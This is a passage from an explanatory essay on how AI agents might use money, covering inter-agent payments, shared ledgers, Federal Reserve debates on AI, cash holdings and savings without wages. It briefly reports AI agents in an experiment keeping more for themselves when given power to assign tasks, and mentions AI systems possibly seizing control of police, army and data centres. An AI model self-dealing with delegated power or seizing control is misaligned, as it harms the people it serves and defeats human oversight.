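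Prices can also be useful inside a single system. *Building an Economy of AI Minds* (John, 2026) describes a project at Harvard's Kempner Institute in which agents bid virtual money for the chance to act, then gain or lose money depending on what they contribute. On a task of moving data cheaply, *Economy of Minds* reports a cost of 657, compared with 930 for a rival system. The virtual money, like food-bank shares, buys nothing outside the system.

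If one company owned all the machines, the machines might need internal prices but no medium of exchange. If AI makes firms larger, as Brynjolfsson and Hitzig argue, more work will happen without payment. But as long as there are several owners, an agent that works for another company's agent uses its owner's electricity and chips, and the owner will want something in return.

Agents do not have to pay for each purchase separately. Suppose that in one day company A's agents buy 50 dollars' worth of services from B's, B's buy 40 from C's, and C's buy 45 from A's. After the companies cancel these debts against each other, A and C each owe 5 dollars and B is due 10, so 10 dollars settles 135 dollars of trade. The companies still need a common unit for adding up services as different as soil data and computing time, and a way to pay the last 10 dollars.

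### What a shared ledger would have to know

The companies could also carry the ten dollars forward for ever and rely on the record. The French economist Jean-Pierre Landau imagines something like this in *Will Artificial Intelligence kill off money?*, which describes machines that keep accounts with one another, enforce contracts automatically and never default. He suspects that such machines might not need money. Kocherlakota's theorem supports him, since a complete public record can do whatever money does. Machines also keep records far better than people in a dining hall, but the record would have to contain a great deal.

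A ledger used in place of money would have to identify the owner behind every agent. Otherwise, if it let each newcomer take 10 dollars' worth of services on trust, one person could start 1,000 agents, collect 10,000 dollars' worth and abandon them all. If newcomers got nothing until they had given something, the ledger would work like money, with each agent starting at a zero balance. Hodge notes that public registries of agents exist, but registration is voluntary and most owners don't register.

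The ledger would also need to record whether each seller delivered what it promised. A blockchain records that an agent paid for a forecast, but not whether the forecast arrived or was any good. Zhang and Shang could check their puzzles automatically, but nobody can check a bridge design or legal advice that way. Automatic contracts would not be enough, because agents may agree to illegal terms. Anthropic's shopkeeper and its manager were ready to agree a price in advance for January onions, until an employee told them that a 1958 US law forbids such contracts.

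Araujo and Camargo found that a record may also need to include opportunities to trade, which are even harder to track. An agent that turns down a request may be shirking, or its chips may be busy. To distinguish the two, the ledger would have to record how busy every data centre was at every moment. It would also need exchange rates between services, such as how many forecasts are worth one bridge design. An ordinary payment in USDC requires only that the payer has the money and has not already spent it.

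Such a ledger would leave companies very little privacy. Ling and colleagues were able to work out who had funded hundreds of wallets, and where the money ended up, from a public record of payments alone. A fuller record would let a drug company's rivals see that its agents had bought data on one protein 400 times in a week. Cryptography can help by letting an agent prove that its record is good enough without showing it. But a proof that its holder is owed something, which any seller will accept, works like a banknote.

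The keeper of the ledger would have a lot of power, since one false entry could cut a company off from everyone it trades with. Zhang and Shang have some evidence on what agents do with such power. In half of their main worlds, the agents elected one agent to assign the puzzles. In the other half, the winner of the election had no power and a computer assigned the puzzles at random. The share that winners kept for themselves was about 29 percentage points higher when they could assign puzzles. These winners also helped the group, which had almost three fewer days on which nobody got a puzzle.

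Some companies also have power over token payments. One facilitator handles 64 percent of x402 payments on Base, and the issuer of USDC can freeze an owner's tokens. But a company that distrusts them can switch to another facilitator or currency. It could not leave a complete ledger, because a ledger is complete only if it includes everybody's dealings.

Landau worries mainly about the people who deal with the machines. Money lets them buy anything from anyone, he argues, and an AI that allocated all resources would take that choice away. He suggests that the best sign of an AI takeover would be money becoming irrelevant. That sign would be unreliable, because the kibbutzim did without money internally and remained democratic, and an AI could own nearly everything and still pay for it in dollars.

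### Wattage and tonnage

An AI that cared only about energy and materials would still need to know how much of one is worth giving up for the other. Suppose it is laying power cables for a data centre, and thicker cables would take another 40 tonnes of copper but save 4,000 megawatt-hours of electricity over their lifetime. The thicker cables are worth having only if a tonne of copper is worth less than 100 megawatt-hours. Some people expect advanced AI to lose interest in dollars and care only about wattage and tonnage. They may be right about what will be scarce in the end, but that does not settle what unit machines would count in.

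It could express the rate in any unit. If copper costs 10,000 dollars a tonne and electricity 80 dollars a megawatt-hour, a tonne of copper is worth 125 megawatt-hours and the thinner cable is better. Counting in megawatt-hours or in tonnes of copper would give the same answer. A single unit would help a machine that also has to weigh chips, land and rocket launches, for the reason Jevons gave, but that unit need not be energy. In the Bitcoin Policy Institute's test, 86 of the 2,268 answers about pricing proposed units of energy or compute.

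Lin and Lin (2026), in *RSDM*, point out that a token for electricity in one country would be hard to redeem in another. They are promoting their own metal-backed currency, but the objection is sound. Dollars have a practical advantage because the agents' owners already owe taxes and debts in them. An agent that kept its books in megawatt-hours would have to convert them to dollars to tell its owner whether it had made a profit.

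## The Federal Reserve's debate on AI: inflation, interest and savings without wages

AI agents pay in dollars largely because their owners' taxes, debts and profits are in dollars. This suits the owners only while prices stay fairly stable. The Federal Reserve (the Fed), the US central bank, is responsible for keeping prices stable, and Congress has also told it to keep employment as high as it can. Since late 2025, Fed officials have argued in public about how AI will affect both goals. Nearly all of them assume that most people will go on working for pay, and much of the Fed's method depends on that.

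### Lower rates or higher ones

The Fed works mainly through a short-term interest rate set by a committee of twelve voting officials. A higher rate makes borrowing more expensive, so households and companies spend less and sellers find it harder to raise prices. The committee aims for 2 percent inflation. Its members compare their rate with a "neutral" rate, at which the economy neither overheats nor slows down, but nobody can observe the neutral rate.

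Kevin Warsh argued for lower rates before he became the Fed's chairman in May 2026. He expected AI to set off "the most productivity enhancing wave of our lifetimes", which would let the Fed cut its rate without pushing up prices, according to American Action Forum's *The Daily Dish*. If spending grows by 5 percent a year and AI raises output growth from 2 to 4 percent, inflation falls from about 3 percent to 1, so the Fed can cut rates to encourage more spending. But in a University of Chicago poll of 45 economists, almost 60 percent thought AI would lower inflation and the neutral rate by less than 0.2 percentage points over two years.

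Other Fed officials thought AI would push rates up. Michael Barr (2026) gave two reasons in *What Will Artificial Intelligence Mean for the Labor Market and the Economy?* Companies need a lot of capital to take advantage of AI, and households that expect bigger pay rises save less, so borrowing rises relative to saving and the neutral rate goes up. Barr thought the AI boom "unlikely to be a reason for lowering policy rates". Eleven days earlier, the Fed's vice chair, Philip Jefferson (2026), made much the same argument in *Economic Outlook and Supply-Side (Dis)Inflation Dynamics*. He also said in November that rates could end up higher even if inflation fell, according to *Fed Chairman Warsh grapples with AI's potential economic impact* (Rugaber, 2026).

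Much of the disagreement is about how long the gains will last and when they will arrive. Alberto Musalem (2026), who heads the St. Louis Fed, explained in *How Should the Promise of Higher Productivity Growth Change the Reality* that a short burst of productivity growth mostly cuts costs, which lowers inflation and perhaps interest rates. If people expect the growth to last, they start spending their future income now, and the extra spending can outweigh the lower costs. Spending can even rise before productivity does, for example when a family whose AI shares have doubled buys a new kitchen. St. Louis Fed staff estimated a 25 percent chance that the US was already in a period of high productivity growth in early 2026.

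*Productivity shifts hard to spot in real time* (2026) covers a speech in which John Williams of the New York Fed warned that people adjust their expectations slowly, so a lasting rise in productivity growth looks temporary at first. If he is right, interest rates might fall for a while and then climb. Lisa Cook suggested the opposite order in *Opening Remarks for the "AI and Productivity across the Economy" Panel* (2026). She said investment in data centres may already have raised the neutral rate, which could fall once the productivity gains arrive, or if well-off people, who save more, receive a larger share of income.

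Paulson's estimates of the neutral rate span only one percentage point. The rate might be about 2.5 percent if productivity growth falls back to between 1 and 1.5 percent a year, 3.1 percent if AI brings a surge that later settles at around 2.25 percent, and 3.5 percent if AI speeds up growth permanently.

Officials also draw different lessons from the late 1990s, when Alan Greenspan's Fed did not raise rates during a computer boom and inflation stayed low. Paulson thinks his patience worked. Musalem points out that Greenspan didn't cut rates to accommodate the boom either. He kept the rate above 5 percent while underlying inflation fell from about 3 percent towards 2, so the real rate (the interest rate minus inflation) was more than 3 percent. In September 2026 the Fed set its rate at 3.75 to 4 percent, and its officials projected inflation of 3.7 percent for the year, according to Xinhua's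 *U.S. Fed announces 1st interest rate hike in over 3 years* (2026). The real rate was therefore close to zero, and matching Greenspan's would have required a rate of almost 7 percent.

All twelve members, including Warsh, voted for that September increase. In October they voted 10 to 2 to leave the rate unchanged, as Gioino (2026) reported in *Fed holds rates steady days before the midterms*. Inflation then picked up again, and several officials blamed AI, because companies building data centres were bidding up the prices of chips, electricity and copper. Smartphone prices rose in October at the fastest pace on record. Rugaber noted that Warsh spoke about AI on 16 November without mentioning inflation, though he warned about job losses and a fall in share prices. Warsh's original argument was about the output AI will bring later, so none of this refutes it, but it does count against cutting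 rates before that output exists.

### Why slow-changing pay steadies prices

Most employers change pay about once a year and rarely cut it. Because pay is a large part of costs, this keeps prices steadier. Suppose a loaf costs 1 dollar to make, of which 60 cents is wages and 40 cents is flour, power and rent. If flour, power and rent go up by 25 percent in a month, the loaf costs 1.10 dollars to make. In a bakery without workers, where the whole dollar goes on flour, power, rent and machines, the same rise in all of these takes the cost to 1.25 dollars.

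Pay that changes slowly also makes inflation harder to stop. Workers who expect prices to rise by 8 percent ask for 8 percent more pay, and employers who agree then raise their prices. Musalem recalled that the Fed overestimated productivity growth in the 1970s and let inflation take hold, and that ending it took a severe recession. Without wages, prices would probably move faster in both directions, and a central bank might be able to end inflation with less harm.

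Fed officials also use pay to gauge inflation. If hourly pay rises by 4.6 percent and hourly output by 2.6 percent, the labour cost of each unit of output rises by about 2 percent, in line with the Fed's inflation goal. Paulson said output per hour has been growing at about 2.6 percent. She would look at wage growth to judge whether a surge in the economy was inflationary, and in March she saw no sign that the labour market was adding to inflation.

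### Steering without a labour market

Wage growth stops being a useful gauge of inflation as the labour share falls. When wages are 60 percent of costs, a 5 percent pay rise adds 3 percent to costs. When they are 1 percent, the same rise adds 0.05 percent, and doubling everyone's pay would add only 1 percent. The Fed would learn much more from the prices of electricity, chips and land, but those can jump within weeks.

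The employment goal would be harder to meet. Barr described a "jobless boom" in which AI makes the economy far more productive and a large share of the population unemployable. He said monetary policy can deal with a downturn in the business cycle but can't change the structural causes of unemployment. Cook similarly said that if AI causes the unemployment, cutting rates might not reduce it without adding to inflation. Restrepo's model shows why. In it, a bookkeeper can earn no more than the rent of the chip that could replace her. A lower interest rate would encourage her old employer to expand, but mostly by renting more chips.

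Neither official expects the disruption to be permanent. Barr's main forecast is that it will be painful but fairly short. According to FedScoop, Warsh told a House committee in July that there would be "more labour" and more wages if AI follows earlier trends, but that this shock was probably bigger than earlier ones.

If wages disappeared, the unemployment rate would mislead the Fed, because it counts only people who have a job or are looking for one. If 60 of 100 adults work and 3 are looking for work, the unemployment rate is 4.8 percent. If machines then take 55 of the jobs and everyone who lost one keeps looking, it rises to 92 percent. If all 58 job seekers give up, it falls to zero, and the Fed could say it had met its employment goal even though only 5 of the 100 adults have work.

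Stable prices would still be a sensible goal, but the Fed would need a measure other than unemployment to tell whether the economy had room to grow. The nearest equivalent is the share of machines that are idle. More spending could bring idle chips and robots into use, but once all of them were running, it would mostly raise prices. Data-centre operators already track how much their chips are used, so figures on idle machines might even be better than unemployment figures. They would still need interpreting, since some idle chips would be too old to be worth the electricity.

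Warsh (2026), in *In Our Time*, named other signals that don't depend on wages, including share prices, the dollar's exchange rate, the cost of credit and commodity prices. He also said that "money matters" and that the Fed should watch how much of it banks and the Fed create. All of these signals are noisy. For example, copper can become more expensive because a mine has flooded.

The Fed's mistakes would still hurt people, because debts, leases and many state payments would be fixed in dollars, but its interest rate would affect them differently. Today, a rate increase slows the economy partly by putting some people out of work. In an economy without jobs, it would make new machines more expensive to finance and lower share prices, so households would notice it in their dividends or in what a public fund could afford to pay them.

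### What bond markets expect from AI

Fed officials differ by about one percentage point on the neutral rate. In 2023 Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish argued that AI capable of transforming the economy would move interest rates by far more than that. They started from a standard formula for the real interest rate, which can be written roughly as

r = ρ + γg + d

Here r is the real rate, ρ is people's impatience, g is the yearly growth of their consumption, and d is the yearly chance that everybody dies. γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value to people as they get richer. People who expect to be much richer in ten years, or to have died by then, have little reason to save now, so they have to be offered more interest before they will lend.

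If ρ is 1 percent, γ is 1 and d is zero, the real rate is 3 percent at 2 percent growth and 27 percent at the 26 percent growth that Musk predicts. If growth stays at 2 percent but there is a 10 percent chance of extinction each year, the real rate is 13 percent. Long-term inflation-protected bonds yielded far less than 13 percent in early 2023, so Chow, Halperin and Mazlish concluded that investors expected neither explosive growth nor extinction in the coming decades. Even in Paulson's fast-growth scenario, with an interest rate of 3.5 percent and inflation of 2 percent, the real rate is only 1.5 percent.

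In 2025, Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi studied US bond yields around major AI model releases in 2023 and 2024. They found that long-term yields typically fell and stayed lower for weeks. Yields should have risen if each release had made investors think that explosive growth or catastrophe was more likely. However, bond yields also respond to a lot of other news, and two years of releases is a small sample.

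A deeper objection is that the formula treats everyone as one person. Barr's point that households will save less assumes that they expect higher pay, but a worker who expects AI to take her job has good reason to save more. If she thinks her consumption will shrink by 5 percent a year, then with the same ρ and γ she would lend at a real rate of minus 4 percent. Owners of AI companies, who expect to get richer, would want a high rate. The market rate depends on how much each group saves and how much capital machine builders want. Musalem, like Cook, thinks that rising inequality could lower the neutral rate. Low interest rates might therefore mean either that investors don't believe in transformative AI or that many savers believe in it and are worried about their wages.

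### Holding cash when interest is 20 percent

Very high rates would change how much money people keep. Economists call Baumol's formula for the cheapest average balance the Baumol-Tobin formula, because James Tobin reached a similar result a few years later:

M = √(bY ÷ 2i)

M is a person's average money balance, Y her yearly spending, b the cost of each transfer into money, and i the interest rate she gives up by holding money. If she makes n equal transfers a year, she pays nb and holds Y ÷ 2n on average, which loses her iY ÷ 2n in interest. More transfers cost more in fees but save interest. The total is lowest when the two costs are equal, which gives the formula.

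For someone who spends 36,000 dollars a year, the result is:

| Interest given up | Cost of a transfer | Average balance | Times the balance turns over in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | $2 | $949 | 38 |
| 20% | $2 | $424 | 85 |
| 20% | 2 cents | $42 | 849 |

Raising the interest rate from 4 to 20 percent divides her balance by √5, or about 2.2. Cutting the cost of a transfer a hundredfold divides her balance by another 10. An AI agent that sold a few shares whenever she bought something might well reduce the cost that much.

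If everyone did this and the quantity of money stayed the same, velocity would rise about 22-fold. By MV = PY, prices would rise by the same factor unless output grew or the central bank withdrew money by selling some of its bonds. Smaller balances would also shrink the cheques that Musk wants to pay out of new money.

The formula probably exaggerates the change, because it leaves out the money that people keep for emergencies and because i is the gap between what bonds pay and what money pays, which is smaller than the bond rate if money earns interest. If bonds pay 20 percent and a bank account pays 19, i is only 1 percentage point, and with transfers at 2 cents she would hold about 190 dollars instead of 42. High interest rates would therefore reduce holdings of banknotes and accounts that pay no interest much more than holdings of accounts that pay close to the market rate. People would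 still pay with dollars and count in them, but would save mostly in something else.

### Savings when nobody can earn again

A worker's largest asset is usually her future pay. Someone aged 30 who has saved 50,000 dollars, and will earn 50,000 a year for another 35 years, has 1.8 million dollars to live on. If a crash halves her savings, she loses six months' pay and can make it up by working a little longer. If wages have disappeared, the same crash halves everything she has apart from state payments, and she can't replace what she lost.

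She would also be more exposed to inflation. Without wages, she could not ask for a raise when prices go up, and cash that earns no interest would lose value. Over 30 years, 2 percent annual inflation would cut the buying power of 100,000 dollars in cash to about 55,000 of today's dollars, and 3.7 percent would cut it to about 34,000. Inflation has been above the Fed's goal for close to six years, as Warsh (2026) said in *Transcript of Chairman Warsh's Press Conference Opening Statement*. A household without wages would do better with inflation-protected bonds, or with shares in companies that raise their prices with inflation, than with cash.

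How much she needs to save depends heavily on the interest rate. Suppose a state payment leaves her 10,000 dollars a year short. To fill that gap permanently from the returns on her savings, she needs about 910,000 dollars at a real return of 1.1 percent, 200,000 at 5 percent and 50,000 at 20 percent. If AI raises interest rates as much as the formula allows, modest savings would cover much of the gap.

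Workers have a reason to own shares in AI companies before they need the income, because the shares should do well if AI takes their jobs. If AI disappoints, they lose money on the shares but keep their wages. The hedge is imperfect, because workers can lose both their wages and money on their shares in a crash. Warsh said in November that a disappointment over AI profits could bring down share prices and cause "a more notable rise in unemployment".

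### Would savings made before AGI keep their worth?

All of this assumes that people who save before AGI will still own something valuable afterwards. Rudolf Laine, an AI researcher, thinks they will, and that capital will matter more than it does now. He points out that talent is surprisingly hard to buy. Jeff Bezos started the rocket company Blue Origin two years before Musk started SpaceX, and had far more money, but SpaceX is well ahead. Very talented people are rare and hard to recognise, and many care more about their work than their pay. An AI as good as the best engineer can be copied for anyone who can afford the chips, so money will buy results much more reliably.

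Laine also thinks people without money would lose their chance to catch up. Investors could run hundreds of start-ups with AI and no human founders, so talent and hard work would no longer make anyone rich. Those who had capital when AGI arrived would stay ahead. He doubts that governments would do much about it, because large falls in inequality have historically followed wars, revolutions, state collapses and plagues.

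His argument about talent seems right, but not every saver may gain. If anybody can rent the best engineer, having one is no advantage, and the gains go to whoever owns what is still scarce. Nobody knows yet who that will be. Warsh asked whether the returns would go to AI labs, chipmakers, energy producers and cloud companies, or eventually to other businesses and consumers. Barr recalled that several prominent American railroads went bankrupt in the early 1890s, and that companies overbuilt fibre-optic networks around 2000. Both technologies transformed the economy, but many of their investors lost money. Savers can reduce this risk by spreading their investments widely, but they can't buy shares in companies that don't exist yet or that their founders keep private.

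Taxes could also take much of people's savings. Under the consumption tax of 900 percent that would make ten households almost equal, 100,000 dollars of savings would buy only 10,000 dollars' worth of goods before tax. In an economy where ten households own all the machines, the other 990 would have good reason to vote for a similar tax. Revolutions and state collapses also destroy savings, so Laine's history of inequality is less reassuring to savers than it looks. Rouble savings held in Russia in 1917 were practically worthless by 1924.

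The hardest risk to insure against is that a few people, or the AI systems themselves, could gain control of the police, the army and the data centres. Shares and bank balances are claims that other people have agreed to honour and that courts and police enforce, so whoever had that control could decide which claims to honour. Laine shares the worry, which Trammell and Ho discuss, that a state may neglect people it doesn't need. If a state could safely ignore its citizens' votes, it could also refuse to honour their shares.

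People who save now are therefore betting that AI will replace most work, but that property rights will survive and some things will stay scarce. Suppose a couple takes fewer holidays and saves 10,000 dollars a year for ten years. If everything then becomes free, as Musk expects, or a government takes their savings, they have given up the holidays for nothing. If wages disappear and the savings survive, they have 100,000 dollars plus returns, and at a real return of 5 percent the 100,000 dollars alone brings in 5,000 dollars a year. The missed holidays would be a small loss in a world where everything is free, while 5,000 dollars a year might matter a great deal to people who can't earn anything.
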